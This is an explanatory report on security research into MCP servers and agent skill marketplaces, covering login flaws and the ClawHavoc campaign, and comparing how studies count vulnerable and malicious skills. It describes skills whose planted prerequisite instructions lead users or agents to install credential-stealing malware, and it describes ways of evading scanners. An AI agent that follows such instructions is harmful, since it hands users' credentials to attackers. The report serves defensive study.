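A smaller check by the same researchers supports this. Of 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, 8 had login flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. In the main study, MCPAuthChecker rated about 65% of servers in that popularity range insecure. The smaller check was much stricter, since it counted only flaws with serious consequences.

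### Tokens meant for another service

A server can also check for a token but accept the wrong one. Some MCP servers accept a token that another service issued and forward it to that service unchanged. This practice, called token passthrough, saves the developer from building a separate login.

Suppose the mail app works this way, and the user has also given a mail token to a calendar app. A dishonest developer of the calendar app can present that token to the mail app and read the user's messages. The mail app cannot detect that the token was meant for the calendar app. In the reverse case, a malicious MCP server that receives a token valid for other services can use it to access them.

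The November 2025 specification requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them and forbids them from passing on any others. Model Context Protocol (2026) still requires servers to check whom a token was issued for.

### Changes to MCP's login rules

The first version of MCP had no login rules of its own, and the project has added or revised them in every version since. The main changes are in Model Context Protocol's March 2025 and June 2025 changelogs, its November 2025 specification and its *Key Changes* (2026).

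| Version | Change to the login rules |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None yet |
| 26 March 2025 | Added rules based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets users give an app limited access without sharing a password |
| 18 June 2025 | Treated MCP servers as services that check tokens; required clients to name the server each token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | Preferred a new way for clients to identify themselves, through a document at a web address; let clients ask for more permissions when a task needs them |
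| 28 July 2026 | Required clients to keep separate credentials for each login service and check which one has replied; removed sessions |

The June 2025 change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) affected developers the most. Under the March 2025 rules, an MCP server could log users in and issue tokens itself. Parecki (2025), who contributed to the revision, explains that a separate authorization server now does both jobs. A server built to the rules in April therefore had an outdated design by July.

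Older servers lag partly because the login rules are optional, so a server with no login breaks none of them. Updating can also force a difficult choice. The GitLab issue *Token passthrough violates MCP specification* describes a server that passes the user's token through to another service. Giving the server its own account would comply with the rules, but requests to the other service would no longer identify the user. The full login procedure would comply and still identify the user, but the issue describes it as complex.

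Some developers also have to wait for other people's code. *ADR-005*, a design record for a Nextcloud file-sharing server, describes its developers' decision to remove token passthrough. Their plan depended on a fix to the shared library used to build the server. Naming the MCP server in each token request also gives full protection only if the authorization server supports it, and many MCP developers do not run the authorization server.

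The July 2026 version advises against one older way for clients to register with a login service, but that method still works. Existing apps can therefore keep running, but their developers have less reason to switch quickly. Model Context Protocol reports that developers already spend most of their integration time on authorization.

The main remedy for caller identity confusion, which Huang, Dai and colleagues recommend, is for a server to tie each login to a session. The July version has no sessions, so a server that follows it must check the caller on every request. Each request should include the client's name, but the client supplies that name and an attacker can copy it, so the server still needs a token it can verify.

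### Look-alike, copied and hijacked apps

The flaws described so far arise from mistakes. A malicious author, by contrast, must get people to install the app. The author can give it a name similar to a trusted app's, copy a real app and add something harmful, or take over an honest developer's account and publish a malicious update.

In early February 2026, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi and his OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found that 341 were malicious and linked 335 of those to one campaign, which they named ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how the campaign worked.

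The attackers first registered as ClawHub developers and uploaded skills in bulk, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish skills. Koi counted 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's command-line program, often with a misspelling or a random ending. Others were presented as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos or working with Gmail and Google Calendar.

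Each of these skills came with professional-looking instructions that listed a helper program among the prerequisites. Windows users had to download it in a password-locked archive, which kept antivirus programs from scanning its contents. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site and run it. The command displayed a harmless-looking address while it downloaded a program from the attackers' server.

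On Macs, the downloaded program was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, login keys for other computers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows malware could record keystrokes and steal credentials, including any that the agent held. The attackers could then use those credentials to get into the user's other accounts.

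ClawHavoc's instructions would work on a person who followed them by hand or an agent that treated them as part of the setup, so the attack needed neither a flaw in OpenClaw nor a clever prompt injection. Because the skill's files only pointed to the malware, the attackers could replace the malware later without changing the listing. This problem also arises when researchers track apps over time.

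The six other malicious skills that Koi found used different methods. Two had working code for searching a prediction market, but one hidden line gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. A weather skill read the file where OpenClaw kept its credentials and sent the contents to an outside address. The remaining three had instructions for users to install a fake login tool.

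By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills on a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. These figures count listings, and a few people can create many of them. VPN Central reports that researchers linked 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. That total is higher than Koi's, possibly because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. Koi gives a total of 335 skills for the main campaign, but its categories add up to 345.

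ClawHub responded by adding automated checks, including VirusTotal's. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that were still available between February and May 2026 and found five. Two used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to deliver Mac malware, and one of these had passed the checks. A third had 22 megabytes of meaningless text in one file to evade scanners, many of which skip very large files.

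The other two were schemes to make money from users. One gave financial advice and sent people to banks and brokers through links that paid its publisher. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before they did. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Koi and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against such apps, so they have a commercial interest in finding them, but they published enough detail for others to check these cases.

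The ClawHavoc attackers could easily open new accounts, so they did not need to hijack existing ones. Hijacking is more useful when a marketplace checks new developers carefully or when users look at a publisher's history. The hijacker gains the app's name, reviews and existing users. If the app updates automatically, those users may receive a harmful version without choosing to install it.

### The evidence each weakness leaves

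A researcher can read an app's source code, connect to a live server, examine a marketplace's publisher records, or run the app and watch what it does. The clearest evidence of each weakness comes from a different method.

| Weakness | Best evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument | Source code, followed from the argument to the sensitive operation | Whether an attacker can reach the tool |
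| No login | A live server that answers a caller without credentials | Local servers, which usually have no address to connect to |
| Caller identity confusion | A run with two callers, only one of whom has logged in | Tools that the test did not call |
| Token passthrough | Source code, or a run that presents a token issued for another service | Servers whose code is private and whose developers do not permit tests |
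| Look-alike or copied app | Publisher records, compared with the names and files of well-known apps | A well-made copy under an unrelated name |
| Hijacked account | Publisher records, compared with the developer's own code repository | A hijacker who controls both |
| Fake prerequisite | The instruction text, then a run that follows it in a closed-off environment | Malware that the attacker has since removed or changed |

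Source code is the best starting point for a large study, because researchers can examine thousands of projects without affecting anyone's service. They can find the Doris flaw this way, since the unchecked name is visible in the code. They can also see in the code that Pinot's web version had no login, but they can find the installations that outsiders could reach only by searching the network. The missing login was serious for a company that exposed its server to the internet and much less so for one that kept it on a private network.

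An unknown server that answers a live test without a login might be leaking private data, or it might offer a public service such as weather forecasts. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what its tools do. Calling the tools could expose or change someone's records, so researchers often have to settle for reading the list of tools.

Running an app reveals actions that are hidden in its files, but the result depends on what the tester asks it to do. The hidden line in the two prediction-market skills took effect only during a search. A tester who installed either skill, asked the agent to describe it and removed it would have seen nothing wrong. Checking publisher records could not have exposed the line either, unless the account had done something suspicious elsewhere. To find it, someone had to read the code to around line 180 or use the skill for its stated purpose.

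## Deciding what to count

Researchers who study thousands of apps first need a rule for what counts as a finding, and that rule can greatly change the result. Two teams with some members in common collected skills from the same two marketplaces about a month apart. One reported a problem in 26.1% of the skills it collected, and the other in 0.16%.

### Five kinds of finding

Headlines often merge five different findings. The hobbyist's weather app could be an example of any of them:

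- A risky practice makes harm more likely but does not yet give anyone a way in. The app might install the newest version of some library every time it runs, so whoever takes over the library could also control the app.
- A vulnerable app has a flaw that someone else could exploit. The app might fetch any web address it receives, including private ones.
- An app with excess authority can do more than its job requires. The app needs only the name of a city, but it might ask for access to the user's mail.
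- A malicious app is one that its author built or changed to harm its users. The hobbyist might have written it to copy their mail.
- A misused or rule-breaking app harms other people or violates a store's policy, even if its user is happy with it. The app might also write convincing phishing emails for anyone who asks.

Risky practices, vulnerabilities and malicious apps each require different evidence. Researchers can often find a risky practice by searching an app's files for a pattern. To call an app vulnerable, they need to show that an attacker could reach the flaw. To call it malicious, they need evidence of intent, which the files may not provide. A script that uploads files could be stealing them or making an ordinary backup, as with the presentations in Schmotz and colleagues' tests.

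Excess authority also depends on a judgement about what the app needs. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, give a formal rule under which a skill may run only if

Tₛ ⊆ Pₜ

where Tₛ is the set of tools the skill declares and Pₜ is the set that the agent's current situation permits. This rule stops a skill that reaches beyond its permissions. It does not stop a weather skill whose user has already granted it access to their mail, because the mail tool is then in the permitted set.

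### Early counts of custom GPTs and similar apps

In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) collected records of 786,036 apps over five months from six stores: OpenAI's GPT Store, FlowGPT, Poe, Coze, Cici and Character.AI. Most of the apps were chatbots much like custom GPTs. The researchers sorted their concerns into three layers: abusive potential, malicious intent and exploitable vulnerabilities. The tests behind these layers did not measure the scale from risky practices to security flaws that the names suggest.

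The first layer, abusive potential, contained 16,376 apps, most of them included because their public descriptions did not match their instructions. A language model compared the two texts for 42,892 apps and scored 35% of them below 0.6 out of 1. Some of the mismatches hid harmful instructions, such as an order to accept requests for ransomware. Many others involved only missing information or inconsistent details.

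Hou and colleagues counted 15,996 apps in the second layer, malicious intent. That is 28% of the apps whose instructions they could read, which numbered only 57,317, and 2% of those they collected. An app counted if two detectors both flagged it. One was a language model that scored the instructions for 14 types of content, such as hate, sex, violence and gambling. The other looked for at least two words from a list of 31,783. The most frequent matches included "intimate", "love", "fight" and "power", so this second detector could easily flag a romantic role-playing character. Most of what this layer found was sexual, violent or profane text, which the app's users may have wanted.

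One store, FlowGPT, supplied 13,562 of the 15,996 apps, or 85%. The researchers found Character.AI's apps by searching for words from their own list of toxic terms, which probably raised Character.AI's share.

The third layer, exploitable vulnerabilities, contained 616 apps. The researchers searched for 232 keywords in the 31,494 apps that either detector had flagged. They then asked the matching apps to do harmful tasks, such as writing malware or a phishing email that appeared to come from a company's IT department, and counted those that could do at least one effectively. This is a count of apps that a user could misuse, and an app with a flaw like Markdownify's would not appear in it.

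*GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, counted misuse directly. Over eight months they collected 755,297 custom GPTs from OpenAI's store. Using a language model to score the GPTs and people to review the results, they identified 2,051 (0.27%) that served one of ten forbidden purposes. OpenAI removed 1,316 of the first 1,804 they reported, which suggests that it agreed with most of their judgements.

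Hou and colleagues judged about 730 GPTs in the GPT Store to have malicious intent, which is 3.19% of the 22,961 whose instructions they had and 0.11% of all the GPTs they collected. The 3.19% figure makes the two studies seem far apart. Neither percentage is a good estimate for the whole store, because nobody checked the instructions of the other GPTs.

Definitions also affect counts of risky practices. Hou and colleagues found that 29% of Actions collected more sensitive data than their privacy policies declared. *An In Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystem* (2025) reports that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. An Action with a vague policy could fail the second test but pass the first.

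### A vulnerability in 26.1% of skills

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They dropped duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and skills whose code repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their program looked for 14 patterns, and a language model then judged each skill the program had flagged. They reported at least one pattern in 8,126 skills, or 26.1%.

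The researchers call these patterns vulnerabilities. They explain that they use the word for malicious code, careless code and dangerous patterns alike, because their method cannot reliably tell these apart. They did rank the patterns by severity, and counted each skill under its most serious one:

| Severity | Examples of patterns | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Libraries with no fixed version; more permissions than the skill needs | 12.8% |
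| Medium | Sending data to an outside address; running commands as administrator | 8.1% |
| High | Hidden instructions; disguised code; collecting credentials | 5.2% |

The same data could support a headline figure of 26.1% (all flagged skills), 13.3% (medium and high severity) or 5.2% (high severity only). About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns, which are risky practices or excess authority. Excluding security-testing tools, which have to do dangerous things, lowers the total to 24.8%.

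The 5.2% of skills with these patterns may not all be malicious, although the researchers say the patterns strongly suggest malicious intent. When they read the 87 skills that looked most dangerous, they found clear signs of malice in 23. They could not determine why the other 64 did dangerous things.

Many honest skills read a secret key from the computer's settings and send it to the service that issued it, so that the service can recognise the customer. A scanner may flag this as credential theft. In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), the maintainers of a skill library report that 28 of the 34 critical findings in a scan of their library came from three rules that fire when a skill reads such a setting and also uses the network. They warn that their counts "are not a vulnerability census".

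### Malicious skills are much rarer

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and collected 98,380 skills. They counted a skill as malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials or secretly sending out data, and its code suggested deliberate abuse rather than a bug. They confirmed 157 malicious skills (0.16%) by running suspicious ones in an isolated environment and reviewing the results by hand. One attacker was responsible for 54% of them.

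ClawHub itself rated 206 skills malicious, a similarly small share (0.3%) of the snapshot that Koc and colleagues released. It rated another 37.8% suspicious, a rating that means someone should look at the skill before trusting it.

These numbers can all be right, because many developers are careless with code and permissions but very few publish malware. Out of 1,000 skills, the 26.1% study would flag about 261. Roughly 128 of those would show only bad practices, 81 would be ambiguous and 52 would have a serious pattern. One or two of the 1,000 would be confirmed malicious at the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues found, or three at ClawHub's rate.

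The second study also covered mostly new skills, as Skillsmp.com listed 15,082 in the December collection and 73,193 in January. It required stronger evidence too: the researchers had to observe harmful behaviour, whereas the first study needed only a pattern in the files. They call their count of 157 a lower bound because some attacks probably did not start during their tests.

ClawHub's 206 and the researchers' 157 are not counts of quite the same thing either. One skill that ClawHub rated malicious is a browser tool openly advertised for getting around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The person who installs it may get what they want, while the harm falls on the websites. Koc and colleagues compare such cases to the unwanted programs that antivirus companies block without calling them malware. The 206 also include only skills that were public on 31 May, not any that ClawHub had already removed.

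The share of skills that a study counts as malicious can vary widely with how many scanners must agree. *Context Matters* (2026) counts a skill on skills.sh as malicious if at least one scanner flags it, which gives 19.29%. Five scanners all checked 27,111 of the skills, and all five flagged only 33 of them, or 0.12%.

### Snyk's audits of ClawHub and skills.sh

The security company Snyk scanned skills in early February 2026, when attackers were flooding ClawHub. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) covers all 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by 3 February and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh.

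Their scanner flagged 1,467 of the ClawHub skills (36.8%) for an issue, including 534 (13.4%) for a critical one, meaning prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. The most common issue, at 17.7%, was reading content written by outsiders. The scanner would flag a legitimate weather skill that passes on storm reports for this. Another 8.7% had direct access to money, which may be excessive authority or simply part of the skill's purpose. The researchers read some of the flagged skills and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9% of all the skills.

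None of the 100 popular skills on skills.sh had a critical finding. Snyk compared the most popular skills on skills.sh with everything on ClawHub, so, as the researchers note, this does not show that skills.sh was the safer marketplace.

Koi's audit of ClawHub in the same month found that 12% of skills were malicious, about six times Snyk's 1.9%. According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender put the share at around 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks. Snyk's researchers say they did not have time to review every flagged skill, so their count of 76 malicious skills is a minimum. They found critical issues in 13.4% of skills, close to Koi's 12%, and many of the flagged skills they did not review were probably malicious too.

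Snyk's public summary was much less careful than its technical report. The headline of the post (Snyk, 2026) reports prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads, but the post's own tables give 2.6% and 76. The headline figures are the share and number of skills with any issue, including those with no sign of malice.

The post also says that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contained passwords or keys, but the technical report gives 0.7%. The post gives the same 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so this may be a copying error. A later web version, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, keeps the 0.7% and says that the count of 76 is too low.

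### The main figures side by side

| Study | Year | Population | What counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 2024 | 57,317 apps with readable instructions, out of 786,036 in six stores | Sexual, violent or otherwise objectionable instructions | Word list and language model, which both had to flag the app | 15,996 (27.9%) |
| Hou and colleagues | 2024 | 31,494 apps that at least one of the two detectors flagged | Ability to carry out a harmful request | Keyword search, then test requests | 616 (2.0%) |
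| Shen and colleagues | 2025 | 755,297 custom GPTs | Use for one of ten forbidden purposes | Language model and human review | 2,051 (0.27%) |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 2026 | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces | Any of 14 risky, careless or malicious patterns | Text rules and language models | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 2026 | 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces | Harmful behaviour that looked deliberate | Text rules and a language model, test runs and human review | 157 (0.16%) |
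| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 2026 | 3,984 ClawHub skills | At least one critical issue | Snyk's scanner | 534 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 2026 | 3,984 ClawHub skills | Malicious content | Human review of some flagged skills | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 2026 | 67,453 ClawHub skills | A "malicious" rating, including some policy blocks | Scanners and a language model | 206 (0.3%) |

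All of these figures are shares of listed apps. They do not give the chance that a particular user has installed a bad one, because some apps have thousands of users and others have none. Snyk confuses the two in its post, which tells anyone who installed a skill in the past month that there is a 13% chance it has a critical flaw.

### Who publishes the figures

Academic groups usually work from public marketplace data, so they cannot see publishers' account records or users' complaints, and they miss apps that have already disappeared. In the December collection for *Agent Skills in the Wild*, 7,353 skills pointed to repositories that no longer existed. The researchers think malicious skills were probably over-represented among them. Academics also benefit from new and striking results, and each of the four academic teams in the table describes its work as the first of its kind in some respect.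 Universities and industry also overlap. The 26.1% study, for example, has a lead author who gave the security company Quantstamp as his affiliation.

Registry operators can see much more. ClawHub gave 50 of its 206 malicious ratings without a positive scanner result, relying on other information such as where the skill came from and its moderation record. But an operator also has a reason to make its marketplace look safe, and it sets the boundary between "suspicious" and "malicious". Koc and colleagues explicitly decline to present their 0.3% as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

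Some of the researchers who compared the three scanners work for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. They conclude that the scanners disagree because they look for different things, not because any is deficient. That may well be true, but it is also convenient for NVIDIA. People have already verified some of the malicious skills in the data set, but the first release leaves out their labels, so outsiders cannot yet use them to check the scanners.

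Companies that sell scanning gain when the problem looks large. Snyk's post recommends several of its own products and ends by offering to help readers choose skills safely. But these companies can also move quickly, and their results are sometimes easy to check. Snyk published the addresses of eight malicious skills that were still available on ClawHub, so anyone could look at them. For this kind of source, the technical report is usually more useful than the announcement.

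### How much research there is now

In 2023 there was almost no systematic research on agent apps. Iqbal and colleagues catalogued attacks through plugins but did not estimate how many plugins were unsafe. A year later, Hou and colleagues still described their study as the first comprehensive one on the security of LLM app stores.

That is no longer the situation, at least for skills. By August 2026 there was enough work for Badhe, Shah and colleagues to survey the field. Studies of malicious skills now cover several marketplaces at once. *MalSkills* (2026), for example, describes a search of seven registries that flagged 620 skills, 400 of which manual review confirmed as malicious. Of these, 262 were in three registries that already ran security checks.

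Most studies examine a marketplace once and treat each skill as fixed. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), which uses skills' edit histories, calls how skills change over time under-explored. Badhe and Tiwari found no common method for measuring security from when a marketplace accepts a skill to when an agent runs it. There are also few independent checks on the automated labels. *After the Party* (2026) built its own set of judged cases from ClawHub and estimates that about 24% of the cases no scanner had flagged should have been flagged.

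Research on MCP servers has the same problem with definitions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites an early study that found 7.2% of servers vulnerable and 5.5% with tool poisoning. Huang, Dai and colleagues later reported a figure of 46.4% for weak login checks alone. Because the studies don't share a definition, comparing the early and later figures can't show whether MCP servers became less secure.

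## Listing the apps and their users

Once researchers have decided what counts as a finding, they need a list of apps to examine, but nobody has a complete one. Anyone can publish an MCP server or a skill without telling a central authority, and some developers write them only for themselves or their company. Skills are especially hard to list because people reuse them by copying folders between code repositories. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public repositories in July 2026, counting every copy. In June 2026, SkillsMP, a marketplace that tries to index all public skills on GitHub, listed 1,640,440, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026).

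Researchers can look for apps in four kinds of places.

| Source | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Every registered server and its past versions | Unregistered servers and all skills |
| Marketplaces | Descriptions, links and sometimes install counts | Apps listed only elsewhere |
| Code-hosting sites | Source code, including apps that no marketplace lists | Private code, such as that of many remote services |
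| Scans of the internet | Servers that are running now, listed or not | Local servers, and remote ones with addresses that are hard to find |

Researchers need to state which population their list covers and on what date, such as every server in the official registry on 1 August, for the list to be defensible. They also need to state whether they are counting listings, repositories or individual apps, and how many entries they lost at each step. Readers can then tell what total each percentage is based on.

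### Searching GitHub and scanning the internet

GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 repositories per query. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, worked within this limit by splitting each search by creation date and number of stars until every part fell under it. One of their 24 search terms, "mcp-server", matched 76,249 repositories. They left out the bare term "mcp" because it also finds Mod Coder Pack, an unrelated project.

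The searches returned 325,580 results, covering 148,919 distinct repositories. The researchers removed those that were empty, inactive or had no code, and kept only those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits, which left 33,319. They checked 380 of these by hand and judged 96.8% to be genuine projects rather than toys, but they did not check how many genuine projects the filter had removed. The 33,319 also include repositories that are not servers, since the search terms included "mcp client".

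Such a filter makes sense for studying which projects have caught on, but it works poorly in a search for malicious apps, because an attacker's new upload may have no stars and little history. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes a collection of 138,133 distinct skills that included unpopular and outdated ones because the researchers wanted to measure how common problems were across all skills.

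Scans can find servers that nobody has listed. Padilla collected candidate addresses from marketplaces, package registries, commercial scanning services and the public logs of website security certificates. A program then sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and confirmed the servers that answered correctly. The last of four runs confirmed 296 servers from 4,110 candidates. Such scans miss local servers, which have no public address and which Padilla thinks may be the majority.

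The scan also excluded servers that required a login before answering the opening message. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested had no OAuth login, but the rate for all remote servers is probably lower because of this exclusion.

### From 21,643 registered servers to 14,353

Even a complete copy of a registry does not give researchers every server's code. In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded the official MCP registry page by page until there were no more entries, then tried to fetch the code behind each one:

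1. The registry contained 21,643 servers.
2. Of these, 17,190 (79.4%) gave a usable GitHub address. The other 4,453 did not.
3. For 2,548 of the 17,190, the repository no longer existed or had moved out of reach.
4. Another 289 failed for other reasons. Most had no files of the kinds that Kraishan was collecting.
5. This left 14,353 servers, or 66.3% of the registry, whose code Kraishan could scan.

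Some repositories hold several servers, so the 14,353 servers came from 13,051 repositories. Kraishan took at most 40 files from each repository, so the code collected for these servers was not always complete.

After correction for the scanner's false alarms, about 7.6% of the scanned servers, or about 1,091, had a high-severity weakness. Kraishan excluded the other 7,290 servers from the calculation, which is better than assuming they were safe, but it means the 7.6% describes only the scanned servers.

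The rate for the whole registry is

R = (14,353 × 0.076 + 7,290 × q) / 21,643

where q is the share of the unseen servers that have a high-severity weakness. Nobody knows q, but it must be between 0 and 1.

| If this share of the unseen servers is weak | The rate for the whole registry is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 3.8% (half the rate among scanned servers) | 6.3% |
| 7.6% (the same rate) | 7.6% |
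| 15.2% (twice the rate) | 10.2% |
| 50% | 21.9% |
| 100% | 38.7% |

The data are therefore consistent with anything from about 5% to 39%, though both ends are unlikely because they require the unseen servers to be all safe or all weak. A confidence interval does not capture this uncertainty about the missing servers. Before the correction, 11.14% of scanned servers had a high-severity finding, with an interval of only 10.64% to 11.67%.

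The unseen servers could be better or worse than the rest, since some may belong to companies that keep their code private and employ security staff, while others may be abandoned. Among the scanned servers, Kraishan's uncorrected rate was 9.3% for those with no remote address, 12.3% for those using the current way of connecting over the web, and 44.2% for those using an older one. If the unseen group contains many remote servers, its rate could be higher than 7.6%, but no one can check this from the registry without their code.

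Researchers could narrow the range to between 5.7% and 30.5% by excluding the 2,548 servers with dead repositories. But a server can keep running, or its package can remain available, after its repository disappears, so this could exclude apps that people still use.

Studying a random sample of the unseen servers would be better. If researchers examined 300 and found that 10% were weak, they would know q to within about 3.4 percentage points and the rate for the whole registry to within about 1.1, leaving aside the scanner's errors. To do this, they would have to persuade the owners of private code to cooperate.

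### What marketplace totals count

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, chose five registries from a list of 27 because they were large, displayed all their servers and accepted submissions from users. They added npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, keeping packages that had "mcp" in the name and relied on a known MCP development kit.

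One study collected 67,057 servers in mid-2025 by adding up six lists, so a server on three of them counts three times. It looked for code flaws only in the four registries that link to code stored elsewhere. Its program could extract tools from 31,058 of those entries and flagged 833, which is 2.7% of the entries it could check and 1.2% of the 67,057 total.

In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces and kept 8,060 as valid. The rest were mostly placeholders, untouched copies of other projects and abandoned work. On MCP Market, only 26.4% of entries were valid. The marketplaces limited the number of results or requests, and some displayed CAPTCHAs. The researchers spread their requests over several IP addresses and varied their search words, which yielded 18% more entries.

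The paper's overlap figures are unreliable. In the introduction, 41.9% of projects are on more than one marketplace and 6.9% are on four or more, but a later section gives 32.3% and 5.5%. Neither pair fits the paper's table, where the six marketplaces' valid server entries add up to 19,346, an average of 2.4 for each of the 8,060 servers. Even with the higher percentages, the average could be at most about 2.0.

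Two datasets from 2026 are much larger. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes one of them, MCPacific, built from 414,733 records collected from 17 marketplaces. Of these, 368,754 linked to usable repositories. Those records covered 124,267 distinct projects, or about three listings for each.

Six Chinese marketplaces supplied 56% of the usable listings. The biggest, mcpmarket.cn, had 134,905, more than the number of distinct projects in the whole dataset, so it must list many projects more than once. MCPacific is incomplete because its 17 sources do not include the official registry and it counts only projects with accessible source code. The source code requirement may explain why only 2,906 of 10,338 records from Smithery, which also hosts servers itself, passed the check.

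In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) searched more kinds of sources, combining five directories (including the official registry) with six package registries and code searches. By June 2026 they had found 78,302 candidate servers, but they have not yet measured how many are really servers.

MCP-Eco also roughly checks its own coverage. It found 9,200 entries in public projects' configuration files that told a host to connect to a particular MCP server, and matched 5,975 of them (65%) to a server on its list. The list probably covers more than 65% of the servers these projects use, because some unmatched entries may be private servers and others may have failed to match because of a naming difference. Still, even with 78,302 servers, the list seems to lack some that people set up.

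| Study | When | Where | Starting number | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Mid-2025 | Six registries | 67,057 listings | 31,058 with tools that the program could extract |
| Guo and colleagues | July to September 2025 | Six marketplaces | 16,950 entries | 8,060 valid servers |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | June 2026 | GitHub | 148,919 repositories | 33,319 active projects |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | Directories, package registries and code search | Not given | 78,302 candidate servers |
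| Tang and colleagues | 2026 | 17 marketplaces | 414,733 records | 124,267 projects with code |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Official registry | 21,643 servers | 14,353 with code to scan |

The totals differ partly because the number of apps grew and partly because the studies used different methods. The studies also differ in what they reject as invalid, so a reader cannot add the totals together or treat the largest as the true size.

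### Assembling 238,180 skills

The same problems arise with skills. *Context Matters* combined skills from three marketplaces with a search of public GitHub activity in early 2026.

| Source | Skills listed or found | Skills downloaded | New skills after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 16,755 | 16,755 | 16,755 |
| SkillsDirectory | 32,896 | 17,611 | 17,611 |
| skills.sh | 79,735 | 125,928 | 112,231 |
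| GitHub | 142,824 | 136,095 | 91,583 |
| Total | | 296,389 | 238,180 |

ClawHub stores the skills it lists, so the researchers could download all of them. The other two marketplaces mostly link to GitHub, where 21,800 of their combined listings (about 19%) were no longer at the stated location, and 188 repositories were private or required a login. The researchers also left out a SkillsDirectory folder of 13,304 skills because it was in effect a separate collection.

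Dead links can also be dangerous. If the owner of a GitHub account deletes or renames it, an attacker may be able to claim the old name and put something else at the address. The researchers found that 121 listed skills pointed to seven repositories that attackers could take over this way. Li and Gao had found the same problem among MCP servers in 2025, where 212 of 1,379 dead links led to account names that anyone could register.

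The researchers could fetch 55,366 of the skills listed on skills.sh, and they took another 77,456 unlisted skills from the same repositories. More than half of the skills.sh group was therefore not listed on the site. The marketplace adds a skill only when someone installs it with the site's command-line tool and has usage reporting turned on.

Removing exact duplicates reduced the 296,389 downloads by 58,209, or 20%. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory lost none and GitHub lost the most, probably because the researchers added the sources in the order shown and counted each skill only the first time it appeared. In that case, GitHub's 91,583 includes only skills not found in the other three sources, and it would have been higher if GitHub had come first.

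The effect of deduplication depends on how the duplicates arose. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) searched four marketplaces for 110 keywords and collected 775,790 results. Removing duplicates within each marketplace left 29,416, and removing duplicates across marketplaces left 25,139. A skill that matches 30 keywords can appear 30 times, so most of the original results were probably repeats of this kind.

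A few large collections can also make up most of a list of distinct skills. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) searched GitHub and found 110,090 skills in 6,876 repositories. The 1,000 repositories with more than 18 skills each contained 79% of the skills. The study excluded these repositories because they were mostly libraries and marketplaces, and it focused on skills that people had written for their own projects.

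Researchers should count a skill and its copies once to learn how many harmful skills attackers have written, but count every listing to learn how often someone browsing a marketplace will come across one. ClawHavoc's attackers uploaded skills in bulk, so a study that merged near-identical ones would make their campaign look smaller than it did to users. Merging only exact copies can instead overcount the skills attackers wrote, because changing one character makes a copy count as new.

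### From apps to users

All these lists can be used to calculate per-app rates, the share of apps with some problem. The per-user rate, the share of users who have installed a bad app, can be far higher or lower.

Suppose a marketplace has 100 apps, one of which is malicious. The most popular app has 9,010 installations and the other 99 have 10 each, for a total of 10,000. The malicious app makes up 1% of apps whichever one it is, but it accounts for 0.1% of installations if it is one of the small apps and 90.1% if it is the most popular one.

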